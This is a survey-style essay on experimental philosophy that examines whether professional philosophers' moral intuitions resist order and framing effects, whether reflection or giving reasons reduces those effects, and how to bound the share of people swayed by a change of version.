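Most participants in the experiments on order, wording and language were students or online volunteers. A philosopher can accept those results and still trust the verdicts that philosophers publish, on the grounds that instability in lay people's judgments is weak evidence about trained judges. This argument is called the expertise defense. Its supporters can point out that ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about the sizes of infinite series, yet nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* traces this comparison to the philosopher Kirk Ludwig.

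### What the defense has to show

*On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath 2022) points out that the expertise defense requires training to improve people's intuitive judgments about hypothetical cases, not just their knowledge of philosophy. Supporters compare philosophy to mathematics, physics and law, and point to skills such as seeing which details of a story matter. On what Horvath calls the immunity model, it is enough if irrelevant factors sway philosophers less than lay people, even if philosophers don't judge every case better.

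Jonathan Weinberg and other critics reply that people acquire this kind of skill through feedback, and that philosophical training probably doesn't provide the right sort. Chess players can learn that they misjudged a position when they lose the game, but philosophers get no comparable sign that they misjudged Push.

Rini separates two versions of the defense. Philosophers may have better intuitions, or they may have ordinary intuitions and use them better, by discarding the doubtful ones before building a theory. The second idea goes back at least to 1951, when John Rawls proposed that moral theory should rest on "considered judgments", which people hold with confidence and keep over time. Showing that philosophers' verdicts shift would count against the first version, but testing the second also requires looking at what they do with their verdicts.

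### Three groups and three kinds of case

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested both claims by comparing people with graduate degrees in philosophy, academics from other fields, and people outside universities. Besides trolley cases, participants read pairs of scenarios about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl, and about action and omission, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer one.

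For each pair, the researchers counted how many people gave both cases the same rating. Ratings of Switch fall after Push while ratings of Push change little, so more people should rate the two the same when Push comes first, and they did in every group.

| Group | Rated Push and Switch alike, Switch first | Rated them alike, Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
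| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialize or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

If training protected philosophers from order effects, the shifts in the third and fourth rows should be smaller than those in the first two. The differences between the groups are no larger than chance would produce, and the last row is a subgroup of 91 people. The other kinds of case gave similar results.

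### From verdicts to principles

At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing the death as a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. Non-philosophers' answers did not vary with the order of the cases in this way, perhaps because few of them connected the principle with cases they had read much earlier.

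The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck cases also varied. Among philosophers who saw both pairs of cases in the order that encourages people to distinguish the cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who saw both pairs in the opposite order. For philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill here lies mostly in finding principles to justify verdicts that the order of the cases has already shaped. One reader objected that fitting principles to verdicts is a respectable way of doing ethics, one that Foot and Thomson both used. Schwitzgebel answered that a rationalization may still arrive at a true principle, but philosophers' support for that principle then depends on the order of the cases, which they would not accept as a reason.

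This result also avoids the objection, which applies to most order experiments, that people who read Push first have simply learned from an extra case. All the philosophers had read every case before they judged the principle, so both groups had the same information.

But there is more reason to be cautious about the 42-point gap than the 16-point one. The doctrine of double effect does not concern luck, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman later listed the influence of the moral luck cases among several effects they had not predicted. Researchers who examine many combinations of cases and principles will sometimes find a large gap by chance.

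### The second study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to give philosophical expertise the best chance of reducing these effects. They invited people from American university departments that they had not contacted before, and 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields took part. Of the philosophers, 94% had a PhD in philosophy and 104 were professors specializing in ethics. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and higher ratings mean the action is morally worse.

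| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

These averages combine philosophers and other academics. The average rating of Switch moved from the good side of the scale to slightly on the bad side. The rating of Push also shifted slightly, and with about 700 people rating it, the shift was statistically significant. The smaller experiments in the section on order found no reliable change in Push, probably because they had too few participants to detect a shift this small.

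The order of the cases affected philosophers' ratings about as much as other academics'. The sample was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups.

The results differ slightly when measured by the share of people who rated both cases alike. The published percentages imply that this share rose from roughly 39% to 53% among philosophers when Switch came second, and from roughly 33% to 60% among other academics. The philosophers' shift was therefore about half as large. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08), and in 2012 the trend was in the opposite direction. Neither trend is strong enough to show that philosophers are more or less stable than other academics, but the 2015 data are compatible with philosophers being modestly more stable.

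The participants then read two problems modeled on the disease problem, one about an epidemic and one about a nuclear accident, with the "saved" wording in one and the "die" wording in the other. Seventy-nine percent of the philosophers who saw the "die" wording first chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who saw the "saved" wording first. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' 47-point gap is nearly as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman found among students.

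Answers to the second problem were closer to those that people gave when they saw the opposite wording first, as if the first answer were an anchor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this result against Mandel's suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If the words meant that, they argue, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first. They also argue that experts who know the literature should have understood the numbers as exact. The first argument is not decisive, because people might read the numbers as minimums and also try to be consistent with their first answer. The second is stronger, since 62% of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects or loss aversion.

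### Fifteen seconds of reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of the participants for considered answers. They made these participants wait at least 15 seconds after each story before answering, and asked them to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. A philosopher who followed these instructions after reading Push could easily have thought of Switch.

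People told to reflect typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds in the ordinary condition. They also judged Push and Drop more harshly and were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% against 54%). But the order of the cases affected their judgments as much as it did in the ordinary condition, and this was as true of philosophers as of other academics.

The experiment shows that a prompt to think again does not remove these effects. But a minute and a half is very little compared with the months a philosopher might spend on a paper, so longer work on a problem might still remove them.

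### Specialists in ethics

Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. All of these groups tended to show larger order effects than the other philosophers, as did professors who specialized in ethics. Among these specialists, 26% rated Switch the same as the scenario paired with it when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

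This comparison is too weak to support the conclusion that studying ethics makes people's moral judgments less stable. It included only 99 specialists, so a 95% confidence interval for their 30-point shift runs from roughly 11 to 49 points. The difference between them and the other philosophers was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06), and it was one of eleven such comparisons.

The subgroup tests were also weaker than they look. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report an 80% chance of detecting odds ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. But they coded each variable as +1 or −1, so those numbers must be raised to the fourth power to compare the order effect in one group with the order effect in another. The tests could reliably detect a difference only if the odds ratio for order was about three to five times as large in one subgroup as in the other. Across all participants that odds ratio was only about 2.6, so the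 tests could have missed a real difference even if order had no effect on one of the subgroups.

The better evidence against immunity is what the specialists actually did. Whatever the true size of their shift, the interval does not include zero.

### The missing effect on principles

The second study did not reproduce the effect on principles. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop came first. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points in the predicted direction to 12 points in the opposite direction, so it excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012.

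But the two questionnaires differed. Half of the philosophers in the new study read Drop instead of Push, half were in the reflection condition, and all of them answered two disease-type problems before they reached the principle. A third had also heard of the earlier research on philosophers. Only 66 who hadn't heard of it read Push under the ordinary conditions. Of these, 22 of 40 endorsed the doctrine after one order and 14 of 26 after the other, a difference of about one percentage point. The confidence interval is about 25 points on either side, so this comparison is too imprecise to confirm or refute the original finding.

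Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that the choice of cases influenced another principle. They asked whether harming one person to help several is better, worse or the same when the harm is personal and face-to-face. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat this as an undue influence. But those who had read Push had just considered a vivid example of personal harm, and taking an example into account is not obviously a mistake.

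The evidence that order affects principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affects verdicts. Order shifted philosophers' verdicts in the expected direction in two separate samples. It shifted their endorsement of the doctrine in one sample, but a larger sample showed no such effect.

### Why didn't they remember their answers?

Rini thinks that these experiments give philosophers and lay people different tasks. Lay people work out a response to an unfamiliar story. A philosopher has probably taught the trolley problem and may have published on it, so they would naturally report an opinion formed years ago, which the order of two stories in a questionnaire can't change. Rini calls this the familiarity problem. Even if philosophers' first reactions were as unreliable as anybody's, the manipulation should not have worked on them now.

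The manipulation did work, so some participants must have formed a new judgment. They may not really have been philosophers, or may have read carelessly. They may never have settled on a view, or their views may change from one occasion to the next. The first two explanations are unlikely, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited philosophers mainly through their departments, and the typical participant in the 2012 study spent over half a minute on each of the first two stories. Either of the other two would be less damaging to philosophy if the philosophers without a settled view knew they lacked one, because they could then avoid building theories on their reactions to these cases.

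The 2015 questions about stability were partly a response to Rini, whose paper Schwitzgebel and Cushman had seen in draft. Philosophers who said their opinions were stable were no less affected by order than the rest, which suggests that philosophers cannot easily tell whether their own views are stable. This evidence is limited because the subgroup test was weak and few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. A better test would ask the same philosophers for their verdicts twice and compare the answers with how stable they had said their views were.

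Rini also argues that most philosophers did not shift, since even the 42-point difference in support for the doctrine of double effect would leave more than half of them unaffected. But the difference between two groups' percentages gives only the minimum share of people affected, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Rini accepts that individual philosophers cannot tell by introspection whether they are among those affected.

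### Five framings at once

Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether these results extend beyond order effects and the disease problem. They randomly assigned moral philosophers and lay people to a positive or a negative version of five moral scenarios, each based on a well-known bias in judgment.

- Focus described the result of an act as saving people or as killing someone.
- Prospect was a version of the disease problem.
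- Accounting tested whether people treat the same cost differently depending on how they mentally classify it.
- Perspective changed who performs the act.
- Decoy added an option that should not matter.

In the Focus scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. People rated their agreement with the claim that he should make the noise. The claim described the result either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed".

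When Horvath and Wiegmann analyzed the five scenarios together, framing affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat larger among lay people, but not significantly so. The results for individual scenarios depend on how strict the statistical test is.

| Test | Significant among moral philosophers | Significant among lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tailed | Prospect | Prospect, Focus |
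| One-tailed | Prospect, Accounting, Decoy | Prospect, Accounting, Decoy, Focus |

Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have a real advantage in Focus. This is plausible because people trained on trolley cases know that one act both saves the five and kills the one, so they learn little from a description that mentions only one result. But finding a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other does not show that the groups differ. In a discussion of the study, Wiegmann said that they had not corrected for testing several scenarios and that the Focus result would not be significant after correction, though he expected it to replicate.

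Everyone also read the scenarios in the same order, so answers to the later ones may have depended partly on the earlier ones. This does not affect Focus, which came first.

### Other experts and other biases

*Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports a further test on moral philosophers. In the 1990s, the philosopher Peter Unger claimed that people would stop condemning the push if the story gave the agent additional, irrelevant options. Adding such options did raise ratings of pushing, and the effect was no smaller among moral philosophers than among lay people. Order changes the verdict on Push less than any other, so this result shows that even a judgment that seems firm in one kind of experiment can change in another.

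Research outside ethics has found similar results. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a study by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot that found some differences between philosophers' and lay people's competence with concepts, but philosophers were no less susceptible to the bias it tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did. They also cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on a short test of math problems with tempting wrong answers, so poor reasoning in general can't explain their susceptibility to bias.

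### How much of the defense survives

Horvath, who once supported the expertise defense, now concludes that the kind of intuitive expertise it needs is "largely a myth". The evidence supports him on order effects in Switch and on framing effects in the disease problem. Professional philosophers show both effects at roughly the same size as other educated people, so the effects are not limited to undergraduates. Neither familiarity nor a short period of reflection makes a visible difference.

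Horvath and Wiegmann allow for a more modest defense, in which philosophers resist certain biases under certain conditions. Researchers would have to establish each advantage by experiment, because nobody can predict by reflection alone which ones exist. The best candidate so far is resistance to the saving-versus-killing framing. Such a defense could support trust in specific verdicts, but not general confidence in trained judgment.

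Order effects may disappear at a level of expertise that nobody has tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they wouldn't expect Thomson to rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. They are probably right, but there are too few people with her expertise for an experiment to show it, and her judgments could be stable without being correct.

The claim that philosophers use their intuitions well has held up better than the claim that their intuitions are better than other people's, mainly because it has been tested less. The finding that seemed to refute it, an effect of order on the principles philosophers endorsed, did not replicate. Schwitzgebel reports that a preliminary look he and Cushman took at published papers on the trolley problem showed no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the author's final view. Unlike answers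 to a questionnaire, papers go through many drafts and critics.

An order effect could still have entered philosophy before any of those papers. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's report, the philosopher Mike Otsuka quotes a suggestion from his 2008 article about Loop, the case in which the side track curves back toward the five. Philosophers widely accept turning the trolley in Loop, and Otsuka wonders whether this is because Thomson introduced it alongside the ordinary Switch case. He presented a looping version to undergraduates after a case like Push and before they had seen Switch, and most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was impermissible. This was a show of hands in a lecture, which is weak evidence. But if Otsuka is right, careful drafting would not remove the bias, because an author's critics would have learned the cases in the same order as the author.

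## Experiments that ask people to slow down, reflect or give reasons

Thinking harder can change people's verdicts without making those verdicts depend any less on presentation. If reflection lowered everybody's approval of Switch by one point, the gap in approval between people who read Push first and people who read Switch first would stay the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that verdicts changed but depended no less on presentation when they made people wait 15 seconds before answering. Most experiments on reflection measure only the change in verdicts, but the effect on the gap matters more to anyone who wants to use the verdicts as evidence.

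### Quick answers and slow answers

Most of these experiments test Joshua Greene's dual-process model. According to this model, fast, effortless thinking usually produces verdicts based on rights and duties, while slow, deliberate thinking usually produces verdicts based on costs and benefits. Push provokes a strong fast reaction that later thought seldom overrides, and Switch provokes a weak one or none. People should therefore give more utilitarian responses when they think more, and fewer when they have no chance to think.

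Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies manipulated people's thinking in the four ways named in the title.

- Cognitive load gives people another task while they judge, such as remembering a pattern of dots.
- Ego depletion tires them beforehand, for example with stress or lost sleep.
- Induction tells them to think carefully or to trust their gut, or prompts them with puzzles.
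- Time restriction sets a deadline or enforces a delay.

In the table, a positive *g* means that answers moved in the direction Greene's model predicts.

| Studies included | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| All published, after trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Only personal dilemmas such as Push | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Student samples | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
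| Evidence that the manipulation worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Several manipulations combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |

If half of a group would otherwise accept a sacrifice, an effect of *g* = 0.06 would raise that share to about 53%. Nothing in the model implies that students should respond more than other people, and testing many subgroups usually produces a few positive results. Studies that combined manipulations should have shown the largest effect, but they found a slight effect in the opposite direction.

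Defenders of the model can reply that a deadline or a memory task may not stop people from thinking. Rehren answers that the experiments would then be uninformative and could not support the model either. This is fair, but it also means that the near-zero average is weaker evidence against the model than it looks.

Individual studies disagree about whether time pressure changes moral judgments. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found fewer utilitarian responses when they limited decision time. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested a much larger sample of about 1,100 people and found no significant difference, with 48.6% utilitarian responses under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay. In Greene's own load experiment, people watched a stream of digits for the number 5 while they read dilemmas. According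 to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's model, the extra task slowed their utilitarian responses. That result doesn't show that the task changed which responses people gave.

In a 2019 study by Bago and De Neys, people answered a dilemma against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered it again at leisure. Most of those who ended with the utilitarian response had already given it the first time, so they had not reached it by overcoming an earlier refusal. Some may have repeated their first answer only to be consistent, which would hide any effect of thinking. That can't explain Rehren's average, because most of the studies behind it compared separate groups. Hu and colleagues later used a design similar to Bago and De Neys's to compare languages. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), De Neys argues that some central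 assumptions of the wider family of fast-and-slow models are poorly conceived.

In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found that verdicts shifted in the opposite direction from what the model predicts. They asked 119 female students in Japan about Switch three times. The share who said they should pull the lever was 52.9% when they had to answer within five seconds, 43.7% with no time limit, and 37.0% after a five-minute discussion in small groups. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing reluctance to take responsibility for a death. However, everyone answered in the same order, and before the second answer they rated ten statements about the dilemma. Seven of these gave reasons against pulling the lever, such as not wanting to be responsible for victimizing one person. The statements, rather than the extra time, may have changed their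 minds.

Thinking about reasons may affect moral judgments more than thinking for longer does. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, told some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to trust their gut. They used the method, described earlier, that separates concern for consequences, concern for norms and a preference for doing nothing. Across three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms, however long they took to answer, and had no consistent effect on the other two. In the first experiment, with 165 people, answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas hardly differed between the groups (*d* = 0.07), so such a change can go undetected in an average like Rehren's.

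Even a large shift toward the utilitarian response would not show that the response is correct. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), De Neys criticizes the assumption that answers reached by slow thinking are right by definition. That assumption is especially risky in ethics, where researchers have no agreed answer to check people's judgments against.

### A strong argument and two minutes to consider it

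Reflection might matter most when people have an argument to consider. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested this with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and keep it secret. Most people condemn them and are hard to persuade otherwise. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the act. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when participants had extra time to think.

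This would be good evidence that people assess reasons and revise their verdicts accordingly, but it has not held up in replications. The original experiment had 142 participants, according to Sykora and colleagues' *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, a Czech report on an attempt to repeat it. Herec and colleagues (2022) ran two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to think. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger among those who had time to think. The students may have differed from the original Harvard participants in ways that matter, but nobody has identified such a difference.

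Paxton and colleagues also reported that people gave more utilitarian responses after attempting a few puzzles with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's replication record, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two attempts to replicate this paper, both unsuccessful. At least one repeated the puzzle experiment.

### Written reasons and the wording of a choice

Most research on whether reflection reduces framing effects concerns risky choice. An experimenter gives each person one of two equivalent wordings of the same problem and asks half of the people to explain their choice. If framing effects come from careless reading, the people who explain should be less affected by the wording.

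The studies from the 1990s conflict, as LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, show in their review of them.

| Study | What people did | Effect on framing |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and Fagley (1991) | Gave a rationale for choices in the disease problem and in gambles for money | Framing was significant only without a rationale |
| Takemura (1993) | Justified their choice | 54% and 81% still took the risk under the two wordings |
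| Takemura (1994) | Justified their choice | No framing effect |
| Sieck and Yates (1997) | Thought about the disease problem for 50 minutes, then justified their choice | Smaller, but a gap of 18 points remained |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. The 27-point gap in Takemura's 1993 result is a framing effect by any ordinary definition, though Takemura did not count it as one because most people took the risk under both wordings. Miller and Fagley failed to reproduce several well-known framing effects even among people who gave no rationale, so their experiment was poorly suited to detecting a reduction. Fifty minutes is also long enough for people to forget the exact wording of the options.

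LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a broader test with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven problems. Wording affected the answers to all seven, and asking people for reasons did not consistently reduce the effect. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 68% under the "die" wording. Giving reasons made a clear difference only in a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, where the wording had a larger effect on people who gave them. A questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking did not predict who would be affected.

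Two of the seven problems asked for a moral judgment. Students rated the fairness of a cut in real wages presented as either a pay cut or a raise, and they judged how much tax relief poor and rich families should get for their children. They wanted the poor to get more relief than the rich when the problem described it as a benefit for having children, but the opposite when it described the same relief as a surcharge on people with fewer children. Giving reasons did not reduce either effect. None of these experiments used a sacrificial dilemma, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study remains the most direct test of reflection on trolley cases.

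Small samples probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose that giving reasons halves a framing effect, from a *d* of 0.6 to 0.3. An experiment would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this. LeBoeuf and Shafir had 234 for the disease problem, so they could easily have missed a moderate reduction in that problem, though a reduction across all seven problems would have been harder to miss.

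### Hurrying people and slowing them down

Studies of decision speed appear to contradict LeBoeuf and Shafir. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* describes three experiments on risky choices in which more deliberation was associated with a smaller framing effect. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, found that time pressure made people more susceptible to the wording of gambles.

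A larger experiment in *Framing, Fast and Slow* (Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, 2021) suggests how these results fit together. In it, 1,846 people answered both versions of a dozen problems, in two sessions at least a day apart. One problem described a man as getting either 80% of his calories from non-dessert foods or 20% from desserts, and asked how healthy he was. Some participants had to answer fast, some slowly, and the rest worked at their own pace. When people saw one version each day, those who answered slowly were more consistent than those who answered fast, but no more consistent than those who worked at their own pace.

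So hurrying may make framing effects worse, while taking more time than usual may do little to reduce them. An experiment that compares only fast and slow groups can't show whether haste increased the effects or slowness reduced them. It would also be a mistake to apply its result to people who answer a moral questionnaire at an ordinary speed, since they are in neither group.

### Groups, and both wordings at once

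Discussion with other people does not seem to reduce framing effects much. Milch and colleagues (2009) gave a risky choice to groups of people who already knew one another and found about the same framing effect as among individuals. This is not very surprising, because if everyone has read that 200 people will be saved, nobody has a particular reason to mention the 400 who will not be. Discussion might do more in a group whose members had read different versions, as the critics of a published philosophical argument sometimes have.

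Showing each person both versions at the same time makes their answers more consistent. Lawson and colleagues found that this was because people anchored on whichever version they read first and then made the other answer match it. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the certain option both times. This replaces a wording effect with an order effect, so two people who read the same versions in opposite orders may still disagree.

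LeBoeuf and Shafir found much the same in a second experiment, in which students saw the two versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Among students who enjoyed thinking, 79% chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the rest. The students who enjoyed thinking were better at noticing that they had already seen the problem, but the wording affected both groups' first answers equally.

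### Reasons that defend a verdict

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has an explanation for why giving reasons changes so little. As Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) describe it, verdicts come from automatic intuitions and conscious reasoning mainly justifies them afterward, so people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their verdicts. Cushman, Young and Hauser's own experiment partly supported this view. People could usually explain why they judged a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission, but few could explain why they judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect.

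Haidt's well-known story of Julie and Mark, an incestuous couple, is the standard illustration. Most people condemned the couple and, when asked why, tended to cite the psychological damage that incest causes, although the story had ruled out any harm. Stanley et al. (2019) recount this result in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* and propose that reasons matter more here than Haidt allowed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman also dispute Haidt's reading in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). A reader may not believe that the affair was harmless, and for that reader harm is a good reason to condemn it.

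Giving a reason tests a judgment only if doing so could have changed the judgment. Once people have answered, they can look for reasons that support their answer and stop at the first good one, and a sacrificial dilemma always has good reasons on both sides. Someone who accepted Switch can mention the five people saved, and someone who rejected it after reading Push can mention the one person killed. Neither has to ask whether they would have answered differently if the cases had come in the other order.

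Asking for reasons before the verdict may not solve the problem, because the presentation also affects which reasons come to mind. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) had people list their thoughts about a version of the disease problem. People listed arguments for the certain option earlier and more often when the wording described gains than when it described losses, and these differences statistically accounted for the framing effect. If so, people who carefully write out their reasons may only be recording the effect of the wording, which would explain why doing so didn't help LeBoeuf and Shafir's students.

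Researchers can test whether the reasons people give produced their choices by secretly switching what they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Many did not notice the switch and went on to endorse that face. Any reasons they gave for preferring it cannot have produced their choice, because they had chosen the other face. Attractiveness is a matter of taste, though, and people may be more likely to notice a switched moral judgment about killing.

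Ng and colleagues had people think about reasons before judging. They contrast these experiments with a series by Stanley and others, in which people first decided a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for their choice, against it or both. Those people seldom changed their decision, whichever reasons they evaluated. The two sets of experiments differ in more than timing, so the contrast only suggests that timing matters.

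An experiment on order could settle more directly whether people use reasons to test their verdicts or only to defend them. Half of the participants would read Switch first and half would read Push first. Within each half, a random group would write down reasons on both sides of Switch before rating it, and the rest would do so afterward. If people use the reasons to test their verdicts, the difference in Switch ratings between the two orders should be smaller among those who wrote before rating. If they only defend their verdicts, the difference should be the same size in both groups, and those who read Push first should write mostly about the one person who dies.

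## Experiments that show the same person both versions

Most of the experiments so far gave different versions of a case to different groups and compared the answers. That comparison shows whether a change of order or wording moves the average, but not how many people would have answered differently with the other version, because nobody received both.

### Lying about a used car

In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) tested whether people judge a harmful act more harshly when the wrongdoer and the victim are close. In one of their stories, as Demaree-Cotton recounts it, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000 miles. Kathy asks which year's cars were defective, Nick says 1983, and she buys the car.

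Participants rated Nick's behavior three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend, on a scale from 0 (morally neutral) to −100 (the worst thing anyone could do). Half started with the stranger and half with the friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse when Nick told it to a friend, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend.

Demaree-Cotton subtracts one percentage from the other and concludes that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of giving a different verdict in the other order.

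### How many people the order could have swayed

The 22% is a minimum because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the group percentages. Some people may have been more likely to condemn the lie to a friend when the stranger came first, and others when the friend came first. The table shows two imaginary populations of 100 people each, either of which would produce Haidt and Baron's result exactly.

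| Would call the lie to a friend worse | Fewest people swayed | Most people swayed |
|---|---|---|
| In both orders | 66 | 54 |
| Only when the stranger comes first | 22 | 34 |
| Only when the friend comes first | 0 | 12 |
| In neither order | 12 | 0 |
| **Total swayed by the order** | **22** | **46** |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 88, and the first and third add up to 66.

The same reasoning works for any pair of percentages. Let *p1* and *p2* be the shares who give a certain verdict under the first and second versions, and let *s* be the unknown share who would give it under both. Then *p1* − *s* would give it only under the first version and *p2* − *s* only under the second, so the share swayed is *p1* + *p2* − 2*s*.

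The experiment only limits the possible values of *s*. *s* can't be larger than the smaller of *p1* and *p2*, and it can't be below zero. It also can't be below *p1* + *p2* − 1, because then more than 100% of people would give the verdict under at least one version. Substituting these limits gives the bounds.

- The smallest possible share swayed is the difference between *p1* and *p2*, ignoring the sign.
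- The largest possible share is *p1* + *p2* or 2 − *p1* − *p2*, whichever is smaller.

For the Mazda story, the lower bound is 0.22 and the upper bound is 2 − 0.88 − 0.66 = 0.46. These bounds assume the percentages are exact, so sampling error widens the range further. The next table lists the bounds for other results, including two from earlier sections.

| Verdict | One version | Other version | Share swayed |
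|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% | 66% | 22% to 46% |
| An authority's act is worse than a subordinate's (Haidt and Baron) | 78% | 56% | 22% to 66% |
| An act is worse than an omission (Haidt and Baron) | 80% | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Safe program in the disease problem (1981) | 72% | 22% | 50% to 94% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 46% | 48% | 2% to 94% |

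The first two rows have the same 22-point gap but very different upper bounds, because percentages near 50% allow more hidden shifts. Demaree-Cotton suggests that where a study found no framing effect, we can imagine the share of stable answers as close to 100%. The group percentages alone don't support that, because they don't reveal changes that balance out. In the last row, it is hard to believe that 94% of people changed their minds about Push in almost perfectly balanced directions, but a smaller share could have.

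Demaree-Cotton's subtraction is correct if nobody moves against the prevailing direction, an assumption she states. It may be roughly true in many experiments, but the Mazda story gives some reason to doubt it. One person who starts with the friend might rate the lie harshly and repeat the rating for the stranger, while another might soften the second rating to mark the difference.

Cancellation matters most when a sample mixes people who respond in opposite ways. In the story of the captain and the villagers, 19% of Tobia and colleagues' undergraduates called the killing obligatory for "you" and 53% called it obligatory for Jim. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. An equal mixture of the two groups would have given about 28% and 31%, which looks like no effect, although changing the agent would have changed the answers of at least 30% of the people in it. The reversal between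 the groups was probably mostly chance, but a real one would cancel in the same way.

Even if nobody moves the other way, the 22% is an average across people with different chances of having been swayed. Of every 100 people who started with the friend, 34 did not rate the lie to her as worse, and 22 of those 34 would have done so in the other order, so each of the 34 has about a 65% chance of having been swayed. The chance is 25% for people who started with the stranger and did rate the lie to a friend as worse, and zero for everyone else. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they are under. Philosophers who remember which trolley case they learned first do know, so the average is the wrong figure for them.

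### The 80% estimate

Demaree-Cotton did the same subtraction for the other studies in her survey, which included 30 statistically significant results. On average, 80% of participants would have given the same verdict under the other version. She takes this as a reason to doubt that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable.

McDonald and colleagues object that subtracting one group's percentage from another's hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment. They add that the result is not the probability that the frame determined a randomly selected person's verdict. The bounds confirm this, because subtraction gives the largest share of stable people that the percentages permit. Apart from sampling error, it can therefore overstate stability in any one experiment but not understate it.

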